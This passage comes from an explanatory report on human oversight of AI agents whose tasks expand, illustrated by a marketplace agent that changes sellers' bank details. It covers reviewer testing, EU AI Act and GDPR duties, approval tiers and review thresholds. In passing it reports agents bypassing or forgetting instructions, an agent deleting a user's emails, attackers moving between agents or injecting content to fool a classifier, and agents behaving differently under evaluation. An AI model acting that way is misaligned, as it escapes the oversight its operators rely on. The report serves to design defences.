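A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the marketplace should also check how many of the rejected real changes were correct.

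The result depends heavily on which errors the testers choose. Dissanayake and colleagues found that success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The marketplace could raise its catch rate by planting easier errors, so it should keep the mix of difficulty constant between tests and report each type of error separately. A reviewer who stops all 12 misspelled company names and 2 of 8 forged letters catches 70% of the errors but provides little protection against forged letters.

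### Practical limits and fairness to reviewers

Frequent planted errors make reviewers more alert than usual. If four of the 400 bank changes in a month are wrong, adding 20 planted errors raises the share of wrong requests from 1% to almost 6%. Adding only five a month raises it to about 2%, but a test with 20 planted errors then takes four months. BCG also warns that too many tests reduce the efficiency gained from using AI, while too few may have little effect on reviewers.

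A test must not be able to cause the harm it simulates. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. The marketplace could mark planted requests in a way that reviewers can't see and have the payout system refuse them. If a careful reviewer phones the number on file to verify a planted request, a real seller could be led to believe that someone is trying to steal her payout. The marketplace can avoid this by using invented sellers, as long as they have a believable order history and someone answers their phones.

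Testing reviewers with planted errors is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer can take data collected to support oversight and reuse it in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers whose bonuses depend on catching planted errors may learn to recognise the tests instead of the fraud.

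The marketplace can reduce these problems by telling reviewers in advance that it will plant errors, though not when, and explaining why and who will see the results. It should use the results to judge the whole arrangement, because each reviewer gets too few planted errors to be judged fairly. A reviewer who catches three of five has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a reason for a break, rotation or retraining.

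Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. To look for others, the marketplace could have a fraud specialist review a random sample of approved changes without seeing the first reviewer's decision. She could also contact those sellers using the contact details on file before the change, which might uncover an impersonation that no document would reveal.

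### Whether better interfaces, training and rotation help

Poor catch rates may reflect badly designed oversight, in which case organisations could restore attention with better interfaces, training and rotation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the supporting evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the old interface for four tasks and the new one for another four.

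Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement, but the marketplace shouldn't assume that reviewers who like a new screen are catching more fraud.

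Telling reviewers about errors they missed looks more promising, though the evidence is mixed. BCG claims, without giving data, that such reminders are often enough to keep people careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice might explain some of the increase. Any extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

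Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are needed but argue that they aren't enough. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, training in critical evaluation and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They report no trial of these measures with people supervising agents. Anthropic's results give a rough idea of how much breaks could help. If fatigue caused the decline over a session, rest might raise testers' catch rate from 5% back to the 17% they managed early on, but they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

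Regular practice could at least preserve knowledge that reviewers would otherwise lose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. At the marketplace, fraud staff could handle one bank change in ten from start to finish without seeing the agent's recommendation. The marketplace could also run the agent on those requests without letting it act, then investigate every case where the agent and staff disagreed. It would learn about errors by both, including some that nobody would have thought to plant in a test.

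## Legal and supervisory duties when an agent's use changes

An organisation that gives an agent riskier work may have a legal duty to reconsider its oversight. Some relevant rules, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already apply. Others, such as the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, are law but have not taken effect as of October 2026. Regulators also publish guidance, which is not legally binding.

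### How the EU AI Act treats a change of use

The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The marketplace is a deployer if it bought its support agent, and probably also the provider if it built the agent itself. The Act has no separate category for agents, but *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

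The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. With some exceptions, it is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

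Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An organisation that buys an agent should keep the provider's statement of purpose with its own record of approved uses, because the two may differ.

Article 3 also defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment.

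*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the provider didn't anticipate it in the original assessment. He finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as ranking applicants for every job the retailer advertises, or using a vendor-supplied setting to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Neither change alters the code or the training data, but both could affect who gets an interview. Providers can also define the original assessment broadly to cover more later changes, so a buyer should ask which changes it covers.

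A different rule covers systems that start outside the high-risk category. Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of such a system, including a general-purpose one, if the deployer modifies its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment.

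The original supplier must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that overlooks such a clause in its supplier's terms could take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

The classification rules, the oversight requirements and Article 25 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 2026 and postpones them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For systems that are high-risk as regulated products or their safety components, such as many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

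If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's new duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private company that starts ranking applicants in November 2027 and never redesigns its system may therefore avoid duties that a competitor starting in January 2028 must meet. Because the test refers to a system's design, it is less clear whether the duties apply if a company later uses an unchanged ranking system for other jobs.

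Once the rules apply, both providers and deployers will have human oversight duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

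Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of effective oversight than listing their names and training dates.

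### An assistant for recruiters that begins to rank applicants

Suppose a company gives a general-purpose assistant that schedules interviews and drafts emails to its recruiters, who read each email before sending it. Over the next year, they start asking the assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' qualifications, and finally to rank 200 applicants and propose ten for interview. Its permissions never change, because it could always read the CVs.

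Moving an agent from scheduling interviews, which is not a high-risk use, to ranking applicants almost certainly makes it high-risk. Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final one. The company therefore can't rely on a recruiter's approval to keep the agent's ranking out of the high-risk category.

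Summaries and comparisons are harder to classify. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task. But Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory, and that a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Ranking people by suitability for a job would normally count as profiling, but a plain summary of a CV might not. Schnurr finds it unclear whether HR staff who use a general assistant for summaries and comparisons turn their employer into a provider.

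The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle the question. They state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them for consultation and says its examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

If the company configures the assistant to rank applicants, or tells recruiters to use it that way, the company has probably modified the assistant's intended purpose and would become its provider under Article 25 once the rule applies. This is less certain if one recruiter uses the assistant this way against company policy, but the applicants face the same risk of unfair rejection.

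The old check is also badly suited to the new task. Recruiters who read an email before sending it see all of the assistant's work. When they read a shortlist of ten names, they can reject unsuitable candidates but can't spot strong applicants whom the assistant wrongly excluded, such as one it ranked 37th.

The company should therefore decide whether to allow ranking before anyone starts doing it. It can prohibit ranking and check the assistant's logs for it. Or it can treat the ranking tool as a new high-risk system. It would then have to find out whether the supplier permits that use, obtain the documentation, complete the conformity assessment and choose oversight that includes rejected applicants. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. These duties under the AI Act start in December 2027 at the earliest, but data protection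 and discrimination law already apply.

### Reusing personal data and reviewing the impact assessment

The GDPR is binding and applies to the assistant whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, Article 6(4) tells organisations to consider:

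- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context in which they collected the data
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption

An incompatible purpose is lawful only with consent or under a law that permits it.

Applicants send CVs because they want the company to consider them for a job, so ranking them for that job is arguably the same purpose. It would be harder to justify using last year's rejected applications to teach the assistant what a good candidate looks like. Schnurr's retailer may have a similar problem with its attendance data if it collected that data only to calculate pay. Before an organisation reuses data for a new purpose, Article 13(3) requires it to inform the people who supplied the data.

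Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Applicants could make a similar argument against a company whose recruiters follow the assistant's ranking without reading the applications.

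The most relevant GDPR duty for scope creep concerns data protection impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 35(11), they must, where necessary, review whether the processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. This works much like an internal reopening trigger, because a change in risk is enough to prompt a review even if the purpose and the software stay the same.

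However, the company may have no assessment to review if it didn't need one when the assistant only scheduled interviews. Ranking applicants probably requires a first assessment, and the company should check whether it does. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so organisations should check the current wording of these articles before relying on them.

### Three regimes that tie approval to use

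Some regimes outside the EU connect approval more directly to how an organisation uses a system. The table compares three of them.

| | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | US bank regulators' guidance on model risk | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) change plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it concerns | Federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Manufacturers of medical devices |
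| Legal status | Mandatory for those departments; doesn't bind private companies | Advisory | A statute permits the plans; FDA guidance on writing them is advisory |
| What determines the approval or controls | An impact level from I to IV | The model's purpose and how much depends on its output | The intended use and a list of planned changes |
| What a change of use requires | An updated impact assessment | Further analysis and a review of existing controls, as good practice | Usually a new submission if the intended use changes |
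| Whether it covers agents | Yes, if they make or support such decisions | No | Yes, if the software is a medical device |

Canada's directive links a new assessment to human involvement most directly. The impact level depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. At Levels I and II, a system can decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. If a department extends a Level II system to decisions with lasting effects and the new assessment puts it at Level III, the department must stop fully automating those decisions. Departments complete the assessment questionnaire themselves, but they must publish the results.

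The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. When banks extend a model beyond its original application, the guidance advises them to review existing controls and consider analysing the new use and its limitations. If a model is immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. An organisation could sensibly treat a low-risk agent the same way.

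But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance leaves controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. Even for the models it covers, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance to the national banks supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that bankers would have to work out agentic AI for themselves. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to request information on AI, including agents, but such a request would create no duties.

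The FDA lets manufacturers get approval for some changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes each change, the risks involved, and how it will develop and test the change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that the planned changes keep the device within its intended use.

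For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its stroke-flagging software to work with more types of scanner. But the manufacturer would probably need a new submission if it wanted to market the software for ruling out strokes without a doctor looking at unflagged scans. A patient whose stroke the software missed could then go untreated, whereas under the original use a doctor would still have read the scan.

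The plan limits the manufacturer but doesn't stop a hospital from relying on the software in a new way. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors use a lawfully marketed device with their patients. If busy doctors stop reading unflagged scans promptly, the hospital has created much of the same risk without anyone submitting anything to the FDA.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that supervises US securities brokers. According to *Spec*, a technical design for detecting agent drift, FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond their intended "scope and authority". FINRA calls for firms to monitor agents' access to systems and data, track their actions and limit their behaviour. The report creates no new legal requirements, but brokers' existing duties to supervise their business still apply.

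FINRA's warning mainly describes overreach, but *Spec* proposes alerts that would also detect some scope creep. For example, an alert would flag an agent that uses a tool outside its approved baseline, or a new version that appears without an approved change. These alerts would stop once someone approves the change and updates the baseline. If the approver considers only whether the agent should have the tool, and not whether the weekly sample is still adequate, the firm will have scope creep without any alerts.

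### When risk rises within the same legal category

The marketplace's move to stage 3 may not change the agent's category under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues matched common types of agent with the laws that apply to them. For a customer-service agent that processes refunds, they list the AI Act's transparency duties, the GDPR and, on an online platform, the Digital Services Act. They treat it as high-risk only if it is integrated into credit or insurance decisions. They also treat an accounting agent that triggers payments as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. Their paper predates the Digital Omnibus, but that law didn't add payments to Annex III.

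Changing a seller's bank details involves no credit or insurance decision, so stage 3 probably stays in the same AI Act category as stage 1, outside the high-risk category, even though the agent can now redirect sellers' income. In the earlier calculation, mistakes in bank changes cost the marketplace 80 times as much each month as mistakes in order-status answers. The recruiters' assistant, by contrast, moves into the high-risk category without gaining any permissions.

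Other laws still apply to stage 3. Many sellers are sole traders, whose bank details are personal data, so the marketplace may have to carry out or review an impact assessment. The GDPR's limits on new purposes are less likely to prevent the change, because the marketplace collected the bank details to pay sellers and still uses them for that. The Digital Services Act requires larger marketplaces to collect traders' payment details and make best efforts to check that the details are reliable before the traders start selling. If the marketplace pays an impostor, it may still owe the seller the money. These rules give the marketplace reasons to be careful, but they don't specify whether a person must approve a change of bank details or how many changes a supervisor should check.

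Risk can also rise when AI systems are combined. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterward. The second system uses the first system's estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's provider recalibrates it as planned and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may become worse at warning staff even though nobody has changed it.

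Legal categories based on use are predictable, which is a good reason to keep them. A company can read Annex III before it buys a system, and a regulator can classify the system without access to the company's loss data. If the law instead depended on expected loss, classification would depend heavily on estimates like the marketplace's 1% error rate, and companies would have an incentive to guess low. Schnurr also argues that a low threshold for changing a system's purpose could turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes his paper, and such companies could benefit from a higher threshold. But a small employer whose staff occasionally use an assistant to summarise CVs would have the same concern.

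Agents make purpose a less reliable basis for classification because they can choose tasks that nobody assigned. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to fill ten interview slots and it ranks the applicants to decide whom to invite. The assistant has then performed a high-risk task, although the company never deployed it for ranking. Schnurr acknowledges that the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to systems whose behaviour determines their purpose in practice. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. At the marketplace, this inventory would include the power to change bank details, even though Annex III doesn't list that power.

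Predictability matters less for an organisation's internal decisions because the organisation can examine its own logs and estimate its own losses. A lawyer at the marketplace could correctly conclude that stage 3 isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and the head of support could mistake this for approval to keep the weekly sample. The approved-use record should therefore state the legal conclusion separately from the organisation's assessment of possible harm.

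## Choosing oversight for the riskier use

The law leaves the marketplace to decide how to check bank changes at stage 3. The marketplace can keep this work from the agent, give it to a separate agent, limit what the agent can do, delay its actions, require approval, or let it act alone and audit the results. The marketplace can also combine several of these.

### Refusing, separating and limiting

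Refusing the extension is the only option that rules out mistakes by the agent. IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, in which software follows fixed steps without a language model, suit some tasks better. A seller could log in, pass a second identity check and type the new account number into a form. But refusing gives up whatever time the agent would save, and it doesn't eliminate fraud, because an employee can fall for a forged bank letter too. The marketplace should therefore compare the agent with the way it changes bank details now.

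If the marketplace wants the automation, it can build a new agent for bank changes instead of extending the old one. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow permissions instead of a single "all-powerful" one. The agent that chats with the public would then have no permission to edit seller accounts. It would pass each request to the new agent as a form with fixed fields, which gives an attacker less room to insert instructions than free text. The new agent would also need its own approved-use record, so somebody would have to decide how to oversee it.

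Separate agents help only if an attacker can't easily move between them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool that the company added without a proper review, then uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account-management functions. Because the company hasn't isolated its agents from each other, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The marketplace would have to give its two agents different logins and check permissions on every request.

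Limits restrict how much harm an agent can do before anyone notices. For refunds, the obvious limit is a maximum amount. For bank changes, the marketplace could limit the rate, for example to 25 changes a day when about 20 are normal. It could also reject any account that another seller already uses. That would stop a criminal from redirecting 40 sellers' payouts to one account, but not to 40 separate accounts. A single forged letter that stays within all of these limits will still get through, because none of them depends on whether the request is genuine.

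The marketplace can enforce a limit more reliably through the account system than through the agent's instructions. The account system rejects the 26th change whatever the agent does, whereas an instruction works only if the agent keeps it in its context window, counts correctly and resists anyone who tries to talk it out of the rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an instruction never to email customer data without approval, which makes a violation less likely, from access control, which removes whole categories of action unconditionally. IMDA adds that different users tend to write such instructions inconsistently, and that an agent may bypass or "forget" them, as Summer Yue suspected hers had.

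An enforced limit can still fail if the agent has another way to do the same thing, such as a second tool that also edits accounts. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the system blocks them. It also acknowledges that fixed rules work badly for risks that are hard to define, and that another AI model may be a better check for those. Accepting a forged bank letter is one such risk.

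### Delaying, approving and auditing

A delay keeps a mistake reversible for longer. If the marketplace changes a seller's bank details on Monday but holds payouts to the new account for seven days, its staff can cancel a fraudulent change without asking a bank to return the money. This avoids much of the difficulty Nagaraj and Lee identified with detecting irreversible harm afterwards. But the hold only postpones the loss by a week unless someone learns of the mistake in that time. A message to the seller's old phone number and email address might prompt her to object. Honest sellers also have to wait for their money.

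Approval is the only one of these options in which a person judges each request before it takes effect. IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk, and suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also advises blocking the action when no approver is reachable. Approval takes staff time, and tired reviewers miss errors, so organisations have a reason to use limits instead where they can. GovTech found that its developers were answering too many requests from coding agents, so it let them run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agents could run some commands without asking.

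Autonomy with an audit is the cheapest arrangement, and it makes sense when errors are frequent, do little harm and are easy to correct. Order-status answers meet those conditions, but changes to bank details don't.

### Sorting actions into tiers

An organisation whose agent does several kinds of work can choose a different option for each. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case studies, did this for its internal IT tickets before its agent went live. It scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put the tickets into three tiers:

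- About 60%, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, subject to the biweekly audit. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects.
- About 30%, such as corrections to the way data passes between systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, but nothing happens until a qualified engineer signs off.
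- About 10%, such as security changes and updates to live software, are closed to the agent. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

Dayos is describing its own work and sells the platform the agent runs on. It reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can sort its work this way but doesn't show that doing so prevented harm. The tiers also overlap. Access requests are in the automated tier and permission changes are in the closed one, but granting someone access usually means changing a permission. A manager who wanted to automate more could exploit this overlap without editing the policy.

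The three questions suggest different kinds of oversight for bank changes. A mistake is severe and hard to undo once the payout has gone, which suggests closing the work to the agent. But there are only about 20 changes a working day, so a person can review them all, which suggests approval. A sensible rule is to use the first two questions to decide how strong the check must be and the third to decide whether the organisation can provide it. If there are too few reviewers to check a dangerous action, the organisation should refuse the action rather than settle for a lighter check.

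Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. It sorts actions into "autonomous" for low-risk, reversible ones; "notify" for medium-risk ones, which go ahead while an operator is informed; and "approve" for high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the check happens before the agent acts. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should pass to someone else or fall back to a safe default. For a change of bank details, that means keeping the old ones.

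The middle tier is the weakest. The marketplace issues 3,000 refunds a month, so its operator would receive about 100 notifications a day, each about a refund that had already gone through. She would probably stop reading them, and the agent would then be issuing refunds without oversight.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter in places. It suggests that one reviewer approve even low-risk changes to data, whereas a customer following the first page could let small, reversible changes through automatically. For riskier operations such as financial transactions, it suggests stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers or through a separate channel. AWS also warns against letting a language model make the final decision about an action's tier if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker who can fool the agent could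 also persuade the model that the request is low-risk.

On the same page, AWS discusses remembered approvals, which it calls persistent trust grants. It considers them useful for routine work, as long as each covers only a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, and someone can audit and revoke it. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. AWS says customers should never approve all future operations of a given type, because no human would then oversee any of them. Under these rules, the supervisor who clicked "always allow" for a seller's phone number could at most have allowed later changes to phone numbers, and the following example shows that even this may be too much.

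### When harmless steps combine

Suppose that on Monday an impostor asks the chat agent to change a seller's phone number. The change moves no money, so the agent makes it without human review. On Thursday the impostor asks to change the seller's bank details. A reviewer calls the number on file to confirm the request and reaches the impostor. The agent and the reviewer have both followed the marketplace's rules, but the two changes together send the seller's income to the impostor.

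The reviewer couldn't have found the problem in the bank change itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action". In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each agent does something ordinary, but private payroll information leaves the company. Giving each agent narrow permissions, which is otherwise good practice, would not prevent this.

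An approval gate at the last step has the same weakness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a violation may already have occurred by the time a request reaches the approver, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the gate through a series of innocuous steps. It recommends policies that take the agent's previous actions into account and can trigger human approval, among other responses.

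Checking whole workflows takes more work than checking individual actions. Someone has to decide which combinations are dangerous, the system has to keep a shared history across agents, and a reviewer has more to read. *OpenAgentFlow* proposes checking each action against what has happened in the same session, but the impostor's two requests came three days apart and could have come from different sessions. The marketplace can handle the combinations it knows about with simple rules. For example, when its account system selects a contact for confirmation, it could ignore any phone number or email address changed in the past 30 days. Checks on individual actions should remain, because a rule about known combinations won't catch a new one.

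### Calculating how much to review

Tiers sort types of work, but cases of the same type can also differ in risk. READY, the framework Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, is a method for deciding which individual results a person should review. Its simplest form has four steps.

First, the organisation defines success for one workflow and runs the agent on a representative set of cases with known answers. For each case, it records whether the agent succeeded, along with a signal that might predict success, such as the agent's stated confidence.

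Second, it uses half of the cases to compare possible thresholds. Results at or above the threshold go through automatically, and a person reviews the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted results + share reviewed × success rate of review

Third, the organisation chooses the threshold that reaches a target reliability at the lowest review cost. If every review costs the same, this threshold sends the fewest cases to people. Fourth, the organisation freezes that threshold and tests it on the other half of the cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the organisation may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases, because the arrangement could then pass by luck.

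Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In a typical case, the agent searched an intensive-care patient's record to find out whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's results but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

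The exact percentages partly reflect which thresholds were available, because a system that gives only a few different confidence values may have no threshold close to the ideal one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five confidence values and qualified only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to people and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, slightly above the target. It failed because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%, but an organisation that looked only at the estimate would have deployed it.

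Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers correctly resolve 90% of the cases they receive. With Sonnet 5, the arrangement would still qualify if reviewers correctly resolved 68%, but with GPT-5.4 they would need to resolve about 81%. The low catch rates in other studies are a good reason to measure review success, although it differs from a catch rate because it also counts correct results that the reviewer leaves alone. The 90% assumption also meant that no arrangement in the test could be more than 90% reliable, however many cases people reviewed.

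READY would suit refunds better than bank changes. The marketplace has many past refunds with checkable answers, and the cost of one mistake is moderate. For bank changes, a convincing forgery would make the agent more confident, so the most dangerous requests would be the most likely to skip review. Bank changes would also need a target far above 76%, and by the 3/n rule, confirming that the agent met it would take thousands of test cases without an error.

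A qualification also does not last indefinitely. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing results, but a material change to the agent or its work requires new test runs. Someone first has to notice the change, and Chatrath and colleagues do not cover how to design monitoring or requalification triggers. Their evidence applies to the cases they sampled, and the method does not alert an organisation when its live cases stop resembling those, so a company could qualify its agent properly for one task and still allow scope creep.

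### Whether an agent should earn autonomy

Governments disagree about whether work like stage 3 should go to an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Changing a seller's bank details is both risky and sensitive, so this advice would rule it out. IMDA instead asks organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits, add controls and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Its case studies include an agent that runs a company's payroll.

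The agencies' guidance is less absolute in its details. The agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation starts with restricted access, expands it as evaluations allow, and reduces it after failures. They call for human approval of high-impact actions, which would seldom be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. One way to reconcile these passages is to read the restriction to low-risk work as temporary, because the agencies conclude by telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to favour reversibility over efficiency until security practices mature. They don't explain how an organisation would know when those practices had matured.

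The two sides also disagree less than their headline advice suggests. The agencies write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as ordinary companies, which may explain their caution. IMDA also recommends that organisations not use the standard form of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, for financial transactions or sensitive data. The two sides still disagree about whether a well-secured agent with strong controls should do consequential work. A marketplace that followed the agencies' advice literally would refuse stage 3, while one that followed IMDA's could allow it with approval.

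*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the practical case that developers should use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, since people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. An organisation that never relaxes these requirements will exhaust its reviewers on safe requests, leaving them less attention for dangerous ones. Performance data is also a better basis than a manager's impression that the agent has been doing well. Stability Solutions, the blockchain company whose employees vet messages to its public agent, expects to drop that control as the agent becomes more reliable.

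The case against removing the gate is strongest when errors are rare and expensive. An agent with a clean record on 3,000 bank changes could still make several costly mistakes a year. The record may also be less clean than it looks, because reviewers miss some errors, and a reviewer who approves everything will give any agent a perfect record. Attackers can also leave a closely supervised agent alone until the organisation removes the gate, so its record under supervision may be a poor guide to how it would perform afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

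Earned autonomy is therefore reasonable where the organisation can learn the true outcome of most actions, sees enough of them to estimate the error rate, and can tolerate the errors made while it learns. Small refunds could meet those conditions if someone independently checks a sample. Bank changes don't, because there are 400 a month and each mistake costs €8,000. For these changes, the marketplace could use a good record to improve the agent or shorten the review, but not to remove the check.

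### The decision for stage 3

The marketplace first has to decide whether approval is worth its cost. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 400 monthly changes, approval takes about 33 hours a month, which costs roughly €1,300 at an assumed €40 an hour. With a 70% catch rate, she reduces the expected loss from €32,000 to €9,600, so approval is well worth paying for. But the remaining €9,600 is still 24 times the original stage 1 loss.

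Two further checks can reduce the remainder. In the first, an employee confirms each change with the seller, using contact details that were on file well before the request. Suppose this takes six minutes, including unanswered calls, and stops 80% of the wrong changes that the reviewer missed. In the second, the payout system holds payouts to the new account for seven days and alerts the seller at her old contact details. Suppose half of the affected sellers respond in time. Both success rates, the six minutes and the hourly wage are assumptions that the marketplace would have to replace with its own measurements.

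| Arrangement | Wrong changes paid each month | Expected loss | Staff time | Loss plus staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check before payment | 4 | €32,000 | None | €32,000 |
| Approval | 1.2 | €9,600 | 33 hours | €10,900 |
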